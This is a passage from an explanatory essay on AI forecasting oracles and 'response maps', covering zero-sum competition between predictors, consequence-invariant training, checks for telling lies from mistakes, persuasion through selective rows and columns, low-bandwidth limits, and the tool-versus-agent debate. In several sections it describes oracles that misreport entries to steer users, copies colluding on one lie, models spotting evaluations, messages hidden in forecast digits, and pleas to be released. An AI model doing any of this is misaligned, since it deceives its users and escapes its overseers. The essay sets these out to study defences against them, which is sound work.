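Hudson's own solution doesn't require the user to choose at random or write down her preferences, but it needs at least two predictors. For the charity, it would work like this.

1. Predictors A and B each fill in the whole map.
2. For each announcement, the director keeps whichever of the two entries is more favourable.
3. She makes the announcement with the best remaining entry and waits for the outcome.
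4. Each predictor's score is the other's Brier loss on the tested announcement minus its own.

The two scores always add up to zero. With more than two predictors, each one's score depends on how its loss compares with the average loss of the others.

Suppose A reports that announcing 50 percent would lead to a chance of 2 percent, and B is honest. The director keeps B's entry and announces 50 percent. A's expected loss is 0.48 and B's is 0.25, so A's score is −0.23. If both predictors misreport in this way, the director announces 5 percent and both score zero. But either could then gain 0.23 by switching to the honest entry, because the director would keep that entry and announce 50 percent. Two predictors that each maximize their own score will therefore not both keep misreporting.

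Exaggeration fails too. Suppose A and B both report that announcing 5 percent leads to a 60 percent chance, and the director believes them. If B switches to reporting the honest chance of 5 percent, the director still keeps A's entry and makes the same announcement. B then gains 0.30 because its entry is right and A's is wrong.

The predictors gain nothing by making the world easier to predict, because an unpredictable outcome adds the same loss to both, and subtracting one loss from the other cancels it. Hudson proves that if all the predictors know the true probabilities and none could gain by changing its report, the user takes the option that is actually best for her and every predictor is honest about that option. He also proves that among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum rules of this kind can do this for every possible user, and concludes that such incentives are unlikely to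 appear by accident.

The result is weaker for options the user doesn't take, because the predictors have no reason to lie about them but only a limited reason to be accurate. If A misreports a rejected option badly enough, B can win by overstating it just enough that the user takes it, since A's error is then larger than B's. With the Brier score, this works only if A's error is larger than the gap between that option's true chance and the chance of the best option. For a founder who wants only success, the best row is the announcement of 100 percent, which gives her a 95 percent chance of success. The row for 90 percent could therefore be off by up to 5 points, and the row for 10 percent could contain anything up to 95.

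The founder can tolerate errors in rows she wouldn't choose anyway. But they matter if someone else wants to use the same map for a different goal, and that kind of reuse was the advantage of a response map over a single forecast. The errors also make it unsafe to look for self-consistent forecasts among the rejected rows.

Hudson considers two ways of making more rows accurate. In the first, the user always takes an option on which the predictors disagree, if there is one. This rewards honesty about every row, but two trained models will never agree exactly, so in practice she would be choosing more or less at random. In the second, she chooses at random among a few options that she would find acceptable if she knew the truth. For example, the founder could pick one of the announcements from 85 to 93 percent. Under some conditions on how she randomises, the predictors have to be honest about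 all of those rows. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' method, she never has to publish 10 percent.

Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks in an artificial world that had eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated network set the true probabilities. A simulated user with random preferences read the forecasts and usually took the action that looked best. Hudson deliberately trained the predictors so that they could learn from their influence on the user's choice.

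Without any countermeasure, the predictors became the most accurate of all on the actions the user took, because they steered the user towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. Hudson then trained predictors on the zero-sum score, either against a frozen copy of themselves or against a slightly different version made by randomly switching off parts of the same network. In both cases, accuracy on all actions kept rising and the user ended up better off.

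In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to steer. Competition between the two slightly different versions removed the steering faster and more completely than taking away the reward for it. The first experiment's results held when Hudson switched from logarithmic to Brier scores, used more than two predictors, or trained the model on historical data beforehand.

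The experiments don't test the theorem's main assumption, that the predictors know the same truth, in anything like a realistic setting. Two oracles that learned from the same records will have the same gaps, and if both wrongly believe that announcing 50 percent leads to a 2 percent chance, the director will announce 5 percent and both will score zero. The theorem also assumes that each predictor would beat the other if it could. Two copies of one system that both preferred a predictable world for some reason other than their scores could tell the same lie without lowering their scores, since both would score zero whether they were honest or not.

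### Training that ignores what the answers do

Bengio and colleagues try to train a predictor without giving it an incentive to misreport. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the predictor's starting assumptions and a fixed collection of data. Training may penalise the predictor for departing from these probabilities, but never for what happened after somebody used its answers. Developers are also not allowed to choose between saved versions of the model by comparing their forecasts with later results. The result of the charity's appeal can enter the data for a later training run as one more observation about the world.

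Under this regime the oracle gains nothing when the director announces 5 percent, because it isn't rewarded for the forecast that she then tests. Bengio and colleagues call such training consequence-invariant and define it by a symmetry. If a swap of future events leaves the past unchanged and exchanges only futures that are equally likely under the starting assumptions, training must treat a predictor and its swapped version alike.

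They illustrate this with a point that moves one step left or right each round. The chance of a step to the right equals the released forecast of it, as long as the forecast is between 25 and 75 percent, so any forecast in that range is accurate. An oracle could steer the point to any target by forecasting 75 percent when the point is to the left of the target and 25 percent when it is to the right. The symmetry requires mirror-image forecasts at mirror-image positions, so the oracle could steer this way only towards the centre. The symmetry protects the charity less. Reaching its target and missing it are not equally likely given what is already known, so no permitted swap exchanges them.

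The safety argument compares predictors that have the same training loss. Some of them are dangerous, meaning that their answers would make a serious harm substantially more likely even though a guardrail checks each one. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply this share. Then at every step of training,

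probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. Their example is a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm a hundred users badly, it might have to misjudge a hundred dangerous replies to each of them. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all ten thousand errors would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They argue that C is modest because training contains no signal about which predictors are dangerous.

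The bound follows from simple algebra if C and R are both small, so the argument depends on whether they are. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors at one level of loss would refute the claim that R is small, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it. Consequence-invariance is also hard to verify from a system's answers alone.

The argument offers little protection against an error in a single untested entry. One false number leads the charity's director to the wrong choice, and by the same arithmetic one predictor in a hundred would get that number wrong. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harms that a single mistake can cause. Their design does remove the incentive to steer, so the remaining errors shouldn't systematically make the world easier to predict.

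The design also doesn't make the entry accurate. Bengio and colleagues assume that with enough computation the predictor's answers will approach the Bayesian posterior on nearly all the questions that users ask. If so, its answers for untested entries will approach the posterior too. But the posterior depends on the data, and if no charity in the records ever announced an even chance, it may be wrong about what would happen after such an announcement. Later training might not correct the mistake, because every charity that consults the oracle avoids that announcement, so the new data contain no examples of it either.

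### Telling a lie from a mistake

A mistaken entry of 2 percent harms the charity as much as a dishonest one, but more data can correct a mistake and won't remove an incentive to lie. Whether the error is honest also affects how far to trust the rest of the map. An honest oracle is likely to make large errors in rows far from anything in the data, as with the models whose forecasts became much worse when conditions went beyond their history. A dishonest oracle will make its errors where they change the user's decision.

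One check is therefore to change only what the director will do with the answer. Suppose she tells the oracle, in a separate session, that she has already decided to announce 50 percent, and asks only for the resulting chance. The outcome will now test this entry, so an oracle that aims for a good score should answer 50 percent. If it does, and the map still gives 2 percent for the same announcement, ignorance can't easily explain the difference, because an honestly mistaken oracle will answer 2 percent both times. The check works best on a predictor that keeps no memory between questions, which Bengio and colleagues require. It could fail with a system that recognises the check, and they cite evidence that current models can sometimes tell when they are being evaluated.

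Random tests catch both kinds of error, and the pattern of errors over many cases can help to tell them apart. Distorted entries should mostly be too low, and should cluster in rows that the user would otherwise have chosen and whose outcomes are hard to predict. Honest errors should grow with distance from the data, whether or not they affect the choice. A one-sided pattern isn't conclusive, because an honest oracle that confuses the reasons for an announcement with its effects, as in the example of the strong startups, will also err in one direction.

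Simulations let researchers test every entry. In the strategy game that Lee and colleagues used, researchers can return to a saved position, make each announcement in turn and see the outcome. They could give the same oracle two versions of a task, one in which its answers decide the next move and one in which they don't. If its entries are less accurate only in the first version, that suggests it is steering. The toy situations that Bengio and colleagues want for training could also be used for testing.

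Consistency tests are easier to run but reveal less about motive. Bengio and colleagues propose checking whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and whether they contradict one another. These checks would catch careless lies, but also honest confusion. Asking for more rows makes lying harder. If the oracle reports a chance of about 50 percent for announcements of 49 and 51 percent, an entry of 2 percent for an announcement of 50 looks absurd, so the oracle would have to falsify the neighbouring rows as well. Asking the oracle how sure it is can also help. An honest oracle with nothing to go on should give a wide range, so a narrow range around 2 percent for an announcement that nobody has tried is a reason to test that row, though the oracle may only be overconfident.

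Small distortions are the hardest to detect, and on some maps they are enough to steer the founder. If the oracle lowered every entry from 75 percent upwards by one and a half points, no announcement in that part of her map would match its outcome to within a point. If she applied that filter strictly, she would be left with forecasts of around 10 percent. She could not detect the distortion by checking her map alone, because it is smaller than the two-point error she should expect from an honest oracle. As with an honest error of this size, she can protect herself by looking at the outcomes as well as the filter, since the altered map still shows a high chance of success for an announcement of 90 percent.

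## How an accurate map can steer through what it lists and leaves out

Even if every entry in the map is correct, whoever chooses which announcements, outcomes and dates it includes can influence which forecast the founder publishes. She can make all of these choices herself, but someone else will make any that she leaves open, possibly the oracle, its developer, or a company that pays for the service.

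### A prosecutor who can't lie

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out how far true information can sway a careful listener. In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to order, but must report the full result honestly.

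If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everybody. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 defendants in 100. He does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 40 |

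When the result points to guilt, the judge works out that the defendant is as likely to be guilty as not, and convicts. She convicts 60 defendants in 100, although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without any evidence.

This works because honest evidence can't change the judge's average belief, but the prosecutor can choose how to spread that belief over the cases. Here she puts the chance of guilt at 50 percent in 60 cases and at zero in 40, for an average of 30 percent. He loses nothing by convincing her that the 40 are innocent, since she would have acquitted them anyway. If she required a 75 percent chance of guilt to convict, he could get at most 0.3 / 0.75 = 40 percent of defendants convicted. If she set a fine in proportion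 to the chance of guilt, instead of convicting or acquitting, the average fine would be the same whatever he investigated.

### Choosing what the map measures

An outcome column in a response map can influence decisions in the same way as the prosecutor's tests. Suppose a fundraising website gives founders a free oracle and earns a fee whenever one of them announces a public funding campaign. A campaign would leave the company better off at the end of 2028 for 30 founders in 100, and worse off for the other 70. The founders know these odds, and each will announce a campaign if it is at least as likely to help as to harm.

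If the map shows how each company will stand at the end of 2028, 30 founders announce a campaign. The website can instead show whether the campaign would reach its target within three months. Suppose it would for all 30 companies that the campaign helps and for 30 of the 70 that it harms. The 60 founders who learn that their campaign would reach its target each conclude that it is as likely to help as to harm, and announce it. The website collects twice as much in fees, and every entry on the map is true. Thirty companies gain and thirty lose, so if the gains and losses are the same size, the founders as a group do no better than they would without a map.

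The website could get the same result by giving less detail, while still forecasting the right outcome and the right date. It could put the 30 companies that would gain into one category with 30 that would lose, and show each company the category's average, a 50 percent chance of gaining. This forecast would pass any test that compares forecasts with results, because half the companies in the category do gain, but it leaves out what the oracle knows about each one.

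Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows how the prosecutor chose his evidence and reasons perfectly from it. Founders may not know how the website chose its column, and some will take reaching the target as a sign that the campaign is a good idea. With such founders, the website does better by showing an outcome that looks good for all 100 companies, such as whether a campaign would attract new followers.

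The startup founder is safer because she wrote her own request, but her map covers only what she asked about. If a forecast of 90 percent would attract investors who replace her as head of the company, a column for the chance of success won't show that. An oracle that helps her draft the request could also influence what she requests through the questions it asks her. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) considers this kind of steering by AI shopping assistants, but tests it only on simulated shoppers.

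### Choosing the rows

Political economists have studied a similar power in committees, held by whoever sets the agenda. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes a large flying club that had to choose its fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about those. Plott and Levine both belonged to the club, had preferences of their own, and had a chance to shape the agenda.

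Levine and Plott developed a mathematical model of how an agenda affects a vote, then applied it to the club's decision and to several series of experiments. Their 1975 working paper, *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, concluded that the way a group sorts its options for voting is a major influence on what it chooses, and that this influence is regular enough to model. The 1978 article says that in some circumstances it seems possible to control a group's decision "by controlling only the agenda", but that nobody yet knew how wide the range of those circumstances was.

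For example, three members are choosing between a large, a mixed and a small fleet. Ann prefers them in that order. Ben prefers mixed, then small, then large. Cara prefers small, then large, then mixed. They vote between two of the fleets, then between the winner and the third.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Fleet chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large against mixed | Large | Large against small | Small |
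| Mixed against small | Mixed | Mixed against large | Large |
| Small against large | Small | Small against mixed | Mixed |

If everybody votes for the fleet they prefer each time, whoever sets the order chooses the fleet. Groups don't necessarily resist this. In a laboratory experiment in Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, committee chairs arranged the order of proposals in their own favour. The other members punished them only weakly, because chairs returned support more often than ordinary members did.

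The founder is one person with consistent preferences, so the order of the rows shouldn't matter to her, but leaving rows out can matter a great deal. Suppose she publishes only forecasts that are within about a point of their outcomes, and publishes nothing if that is better. The table shows what she would do with different selections of rows from the same accurate map.

| Rows in the map | What she does | Chance of success |
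|---|---|---|
| Every point from 0 to 100, and silence | Publishes 90% | 90% |
| Every point from 0 to 80, and silence | Publishes 80% | 80% |
| Every point from 0 to 70, and silence | Stays silent | 40% |
| Every point from 0 to 70, without silence | Publishes 12% | 11% |

The third selection could come with a sensible-sounding reason, such as that no company like hers has ever announced more than 70 percent, but the selection would lose her 50 points.

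Including the best option isn't always enough either. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models an AI assistant that shows a customer two products, and finds that the customer may choose the worse one because of how the two compare. A founder comparing percentages in one column is less likely to make this mistake than a shopper, but the risk returns if she also has to weigh money, control and reputation.

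### Experiments on people's choices

No experiment has tested response maps themselves. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. In it, 192 people aged 18 to 28 each named a decision they were facing and two options, such as law school or medical school. Some then talked to AI avatars of themselves 30 years older, each portrayed as having lived with one of the options. A control group imagined the future without avatars.

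Among people who met only the avatar for option A, 18.4 percent moved to A, compared with 8.1 percent of the control group. For option B, the figures were 15.4 and 5.3 percent. Each group had fewer than 40 people, and neither difference was statistically significant by the usual standard. Among people who met avatars for both options, 34.2 percent changed their choice, some in each direction, compared with 10.8 percent of the control group.

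For another group, the system added a third option based on the person's own goals, along with an avatar who had chosen it. Eight of the 40 people in this group adopted the new option, while one of the 37 in the control group ended up with an option outside their original two. The control group received no suggestion, so the gap is partly because people can take up an idea once they hear it. Someone who adds options to a map can still influence choices in this way.

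A larger experiment separates the effect of listing options from the effect of talking about them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people each choose an e-book to receive. They labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time.

| How people saw the sponsored books | Share who chose one |
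|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
| First in an AI chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Recommended by a chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Recommended by a chatbot with instructions to persuade unnoticed | 40.7% |

Putting the sponsored books first made little difference, and the gap between the search engine and the neutral chatbot could be chance. The chatbot's recommendations had a large effect, which the warning barely reduced. Only 22.3 percent of the third group reported noticing any bias. But the persuasive chatbots generated their own wording, so some of their influence may have come from exaggeration.

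*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing truthful influence. In studies with 10,101 people, researchers at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or an investment fund. They told one version to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear, and another not to invent information or deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards that also favoured one side.

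On public policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards and got more people to agree to sign a petition. The two versions did about equally well, although the one told to manipulate used manipulative techniques in 30.3 percent of its replies and the other in 8.8 percent. In finance, both versions got more people than the cards did to switch funds and to stake a bonus on their choice. On health, the version told not to deceive did no better than the cards, and did worse on one measure. So a model can influence people's choices without being told to mislead them, but how much depends on the subject.

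In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 versions of language models six true facts about a decision, three in favour and three against, and asked for a summary. They then repeated the request with an institutional goal, such as increasing enrolment at a university. The models almost never dropped facts because of the goal. Even the model whose selection of facts changed most shifted by only about one fact in ten summaries. But with the goal, all of them worded the facts more favourably, describing a cost as "just $8,900", for instance. They also put favourable facts earlier. In pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the favourable one came first between 4 and 17 percentage points more often.

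Neither habit can appear in a table of numbers in a fixed order, which is a good reason to ask for a map instead of a conversation about one. But Giannouris and colleagues themselves supplied the facts, so we can't tell from their result which columns a model with a goal would choose.

A long map may also persuade by its length. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. The study doesn't show whether each claim adds something or a long case just looks strong. If the same happens with tables, the fundraising website could promote campaigns by adding true columns that hardly matter.

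The evidence on whether AI can change what people do, as well as what they think, is mixed. In two experiments with 14,779 people, Tappin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI models could get people to sign real petitions and donate money, but found no evidence that larger effects on opinions went with larger effects on behaviour. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) had people decide how much of a £97 lottery prize to give to charity if they won. Those who discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 preferred its advice to a human's, but neither kind of advice changed how much people gave. The results may differ because the models in Tappin's experiments were trying to persuade people.

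### Announcements too numerous to list

The founder's forecasts are whole percentages, so she can ask about all of them. She can't do this with announcements in ordinary language. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, different 100-word statements. Nearly all are gibberish, but even if only one in 10³⁰⁰ made sense, 10¹⁰⁰ would remain, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

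Somebody therefore has to draw up a shortlist. If the founder asks for the ten statements that would give her company the best chance, the oracle has to search for the words that move investors most. People build oracles to avoid this kind of goal-directed search. The oracle does it here even if all its predictions are honest and it has no goal of its own, because the founder gave it one in her request.

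The winning statements may work in ways the founder would not have considered, such as by hinting that a rival is about to collapse. Suppose that one sensible statement in a million works by a means she would reject. A random sample of 100 statements has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one. A search through a billion statements would find about a thousand, and if they move investors more than honest statements do, they will fill all ten places. A column for the chance of success would show that these ten are likely to succeed, but not how they work.

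Even a forecast that is just a number can change what people do if the number is unusual enough. Armstrong imagines a company that is worth a million dollars and makes $100,000 a year. Its owner asks an oracle for next year's profit. If the answer is zero, she may assume that disaster is coming and close the company, which makes the forecast true. If the answer is ten million, she may cancel her sound projects and put everything into the one gamble that could earn that much. Armstrong thinks that most forecasts don't change behaviour this much, but he worries that a capable oracle might find the ones that do, perhaps by learning gradually from the small effects of ordinary forecasts.

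A response map would show the owner that a forecast of zero leads to closure. It would help more if it also listed what she would do after each forecast. Otherwise she might see a high expected profit beside the forecast of ten million without noticing that the profit depends on her betting the company.

### How much a map can carry

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which limits steering by restricting how much information it can transmit. Its operators estimate the length of the shortest message that could be dangerous and allow only shorter answers. They measure length in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer. A forecast in whole percentages has 101 possible values, so it carries log₂ 101, or about 6.7, bits. A map of 101 such forecasts carries about 670 bits, as much as 50 words from a 10,000-word vocabulary.

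In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the operators trust messages of up to 5 bits, enough for 32 different answers. Under that limit, the founder could ask for one forecast to the nearest four points, but not for a map.

Asking for one row at a time wouldn't solve this. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a question with 1,024 possible answers, in which one oracle supplies the first 5 bits and another supplies the last 5. Each half is harmless on its own, but the oracles could choose halves that form a dangerous message when the operators combine them. They argue that splitting a question is safe only if the operators can check and reward each answer before asking for the next. The founder can't do that, because she can check at most one row of her map against an outcome.

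The 670 bits are a worst case, because an oracle can use them all only if it can write any numbers at all. If every entry has to be exactly right, the facts determine the numbers and there is no room for a message. If the founder would accept any whole number within two points of the truth, the oracle has five choices for each entry, which gives it about 235 bits in all, or 18 words. A person reading a column of percentages is unlikely to find a message in it, but numbers with many digits are riskier unless they are rounded. Armstrong's example is a fourteen-digit profit forecast whose digits, read as letters of the alphabet, spell out what the company should build.

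Whoever chooses the rows has some freedom even when the entries are perfect. There are about 19 trillion ways to pick ten rows out of 101, which is 44 bits of choice. A free choice of 100 words gives about 1,330 bits, twice as many as the whole numerical map.

But the number of bits in an answer doesn't measure how much harm it can do. Choosing between forecasts of 10 and 90 percent takes one bit and changes the startup's chance by 80 points. Limiting an answer's length protects the founder mainly against elaborate messages, such as a plan that persuades people to release the oracle.

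The limit also makes the oracle less useful. In *Contest*, a 2019 post that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong points out that users of such designs can't ask whatever they like or have long discussions to clarify terms. One commenter adds that an oracle choosing from a short list of actions could still steer the outcome. If one action would stop a hostile AI from emerging, and the oracle would gain from that AI's success, the oracle could recommend a different action.

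### Limiting the choice of contents

The founder can write down the announcements, outcomes and dates before she consults the oracle, so that nobody chooses them based on the entries. This would have stopped the fundraising website from replacing the end of 2028 with a date three months away. But she can list only what she thinks of. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, a list fixed in advance would have kept the third option from all eight people who adopted it.

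For numerical forecasts, the founder can use a uniform grid that covers every whole percentage and every quarter up to the end of 2028. Nobody then chooses which rows or dates to leave out, though she still has to choose the outcomes. But a map with 101 announcements, ten outcomes and eight dates has 8,080 entries, so she may want an AI system to read it for her. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested AI assistants that shop for customers in a simulated market. It found that they chose worse when they had more search results to consider, and that the least affected assistant, GPT-4o, got its customers 4.3 percent less value with a hundred results than with three. Newer models may cope better. For a table of numbers, she can also avoid the problem with a few lines of ordinary code that apply her own criterion to every row.

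Announcements in words can't be laid out on a grid, so she can instead draw candidates at random from a collection that nobody assembled for its effects, such as statements other startups have published. She then asks the oracle for an entry for each. If she draws 300, she has a 95 percent chance of including at least one from the best 1 percent of the collection. Similarly, a commenter on *Contest* suggests asking what would happen after each of several possible actions and then choosing among them. The commenter calls this a kind of quantilizer, a system that picks at random from the better part of a set of ordinary options instead of searching for the very best.

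Picking at random puts a calculable limit on the danger. If the founder picks at random from the best tenth of the collection, the chance of picking any type of statement is at most ten times that type's share of the collection. A type that makes up one statement in a million therefore has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being picked. But she gives up any exceptional statement that a search would have found. Someone will also have to rewrite other companies' statements to suit hers, and that person chooses the words.

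Armstrong and O'Rourke test an oracle's recommendations against random choices. If the oracle recommends a research project, its operators fund that project and another drawn at random from the same list, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. A charity that runs many appeals could test its shortlists this way, but the founder has only one company. The reward also gives the oracle a stake in the results.

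Several predictors can each propose rows and columns, and the founder can combine their lists. A row or column is then missing only if every predictor leaves it out. But predictors tend to share habits. Every model that Giannouris and colleagues tested shifted its wording in favour of the goal, whichever company had built it. Hudson's competition between predictors doesn't address this, because it rewards accurate entries for a fixed list of options. And if the predictors can cooperate, each extra list gives them more room to split a message across the lists.

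The founder can also ask the oracle, "Which outcome that isn't on this map would most change my choice?" This takes little effort, and an honest oracle would tell her that she might lose control of the company. But to answer, the oracle has to rank facts by their effect on her decision, which is what a manipulative adviser would do. Instead, she can give it a standard checklist, such as the risks a lawyer reviews before a sale of shares, and ask only which items differ by more than five points between the two announcements she is considering.

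Fixing a map's contents by a rule is more reliable than having somebody review the finished map for fairness. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had reviewers label the tactics that people and AI models used when they argued for right or wrong answers. The reviewers agreed least about which statements were technically true but misleading. Their agreement was 0.36 on one measure and 0.44 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The paper suggests that such statements are harder to spot than false ones. An auditor can easily check that a map contains every row from 0 to 100, but two auditors could disagree about whether a hand-picked set of ten is misleading.

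## Judging whether the system is still a tool

Suppose every entry in the founder's map is accurate and she wrote the request herself, so neither false entries nor a slanted selection can steer her. She still has to use the map to decide on one announcement, and she could let a program do that. Nobody would then look at the oracle's predictions before they shaped what investors hear, and it would no longer be obvious that she is using a tool.

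### Showing a plan and carrying it out

The dispute about AI tools goes back to *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), which explained why the charity evaluator GiveWell wouldn't recommend the institute, a small organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky, a director of GiveWell, objected that the institute planned for AI agents and neglected AI tools. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings.

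In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including A, its likely consequences and other actions that score well, whereas the agent carries out A. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software, so Karnofsky thought that people who could build a powerful agent could probably build a tool instead. He saw no reason to expect such a tool to deceive its user, though it might misunderstand a question. He contrasted it with the oracle of earlier discussions, an AI with its own goals that people keep confined.

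A response map fits this description of a tool better than Google Maps does. Google Maps picks a best route before it displays anything. The founder's map gives the outcome of every announcement without recommending any of them, and it has no parameter P until she supplies one.

The institute answered that both of the tool's steps, finding a good plan and explaining it, are harder than they sound. Google Maps can't score every possible route, so it searches with shortcuts, and its answer depends on those shortcuts as well as on what the driver wants. An AI that planned in every area of life would need far more powerful ways of searching. Explaining the result is also difficult. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn, the full reason is a tree of billions of positions. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, doctors may have no way to check that the protein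 will fold as predicted.

Designers might respond by having the program score its answers by how accurate a picture they give the user. This gives the program a reason to choose its words for their effect. Suppose a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease, and the program answers that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and kills himself, which makes the prediction true and ends the disease at no cost.

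The difficulty with search doesn't arise for the founder's 101 percentages, because the oracle can evaluate all of them, but it does arise when the announcements are statements in ordinary words. In the patient's case, a map would list "You will die soon" as one row among many, and a doctor would read that row before the patient heard anything. The doctor would still need a column for whether the patient survives, because the columns for the disease and its cost would both look excellent in that row.

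### Choosing an answer for its effects

Some researchers who want to build safe oracles classify a system by how it picks its output. They consider it a goal-seeking agent if it uses its model of the world to predict the effects of its own output and picks the output partly for those effects, even if its goal is only to answer the question. They don't consider it goal-seeking if it predicts the effects but doesn't use them to pick its output.

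A predictor that reports a response map has to model the effects of announcements because the founder asked about them, but its output is the map, where the announcements are hypothetical. It passes the criterion if each entry is its best estimate. It fails if it chooses an entry because of what the founder will do after reading it, as in the charity's case, where a false 2 percent led the director to reject the better forecast. The founder can't tell from the numbers which kind of predictor she has.

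An oracle that gives a single forecast is harder to classify. To find a forecast that will come true, it has to predict the effects of each candidate, and forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 percent would all come true. An oracle that stops at the first of these it finds has used the effects to check that its answer is true, but one that prefers 90 percent because the company then does well has a goal. People who find even the first kind of oracle too risky would ask only about worlds where the oracle plays no part, for example by asking how a person would most likely find a cure for Alzheimer's disease if advanced AI didn't exist.

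### An agent made of beliefs

Some things come true only if a person believes them. For example, a placebo may cure a patient who knows it is a placebo, as long as she expects it to work. If her belief would be correct whether she expected to recover or not, she may as well expect to recover. Decision theorists have turned this idea into a rule called fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT.

The agent starts with a function b, which takes the probabilities the agent might believe and returns the probabilities that would be correct if the agent believed them. This is a response map with beliefs in place of announcements. The agent then follows two rules.

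1. It may hold only a belief p for which b(p) = p, so that the belief doesn't refute itself.
2. Among the beliefs that pass, it holds the one with the highest expected utility, where utility U is a number for how good an outcome is.

In one expression, the agent believes

p* = the p that maximises E_p[U], among all p with b(p) = p.

If b is continuous, at least one such belief exists, for the same reason that Simon's graph must meet the diagonal. In the founder's case, b is the map g and the candidates are 10, 80 and 90 percent. An agent that wants the company to succeed believes 90 percent. The founder could have committed to the same criterion in advance.

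The two rules are enough to control a machine. Suppose an engineer wires a robot's motor to start whenever the robot's probability that the motor will start is above 0.75. Then b returns 1 for any belief above 0.75 and 0 for any other, so the only consistent beliefs are 0 and 1. If the robot does better with the motor running, it believes 1, and the motor starts in response to that forecast, without a command.

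The engineer could instead make the motor start with whatever probability the robot assigns to its starting, so that every belief is self-consistent. If running the motor is worth 5 and leaving it off is worth 0, the expected utility of belief p is 5p, which is highest at p = 1. Choosing that belief starts the motor, just as comparing the two actions and taking the better one would. So a map of self-fulfilling beliefs, together with a rule that picks the best of them, can reproduce ordinary goal-directed choice wherever the world responds to the beliefs.

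The founder's investors respond to forecasts the way the motor responds to beliefs, so a map plus something that chooses from it is an agent. The predictor's share in that agent depends on who does the choosing. If the founder chooses, she is the agent and the map is her information. She can also publish a forecast of 100 percent while knowing that the chance is 95. FixDT rules this out because it deals with beliefs, and a believer can't knowingly hold a false one.

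Under FixDT, a little confidence in a false hypothesis can lead an agent to a belief at which it can't discover the mistake. Suppose the agent gives 98 percent of its confidence to the true map and 2 percent to a false hypothesis that the outcome always lands halfway between the announcement and 10 percent. The agent's own map is the weighted average of the two. For a belief of 90 percent, it predicts an outcome of 0.98 × 90 + 0.02 × 50 = 89.2 percent, so 90 is no longer self-consistent. The only self-consistent belief is 10 percent, so the agent adopts it. Both hypotheses predict 10 percent there, so no outcome can correct the mistake. This is the founder's problem of untested entries again, made worse by FixDT's strict requirement of self-consistency. A person who saw a predicted outcome of 89.2 percent for an announcement of 90 could publish 90 anyway.

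### One line of code

Building a chooser takes very little work. Suppose the founder stores her map in a program as R, so that R[q] is the chance of success after announcing q, and writes a function called loss for how bad she considers each result. In the programming language Python, this line displays the best announcement:

`print(min(R, key=lambda q: loss(q, R[q])))`

The word "min" makes the program go through every announcement and return the one with the lowest loss. Suppose she has also written a function called publish, which emails a forecast to her investors. She can then change one word:

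`publish(min(R, key=lambda q: loss(q, R[q])))`

The first line is the tool in Karnofsky's description and the second is the agent. The oracle computes the same map for both. If the loss is the chance of failure, the second line outputs a forecast of certain success for the investors. If she also counts the gap between forecast and outcome, it outputs 95 percent. Kim and Perdomo designed their omnipredictor to let a user supply any loss from a large collection afterwards, and each of those losses would give a different agent here.

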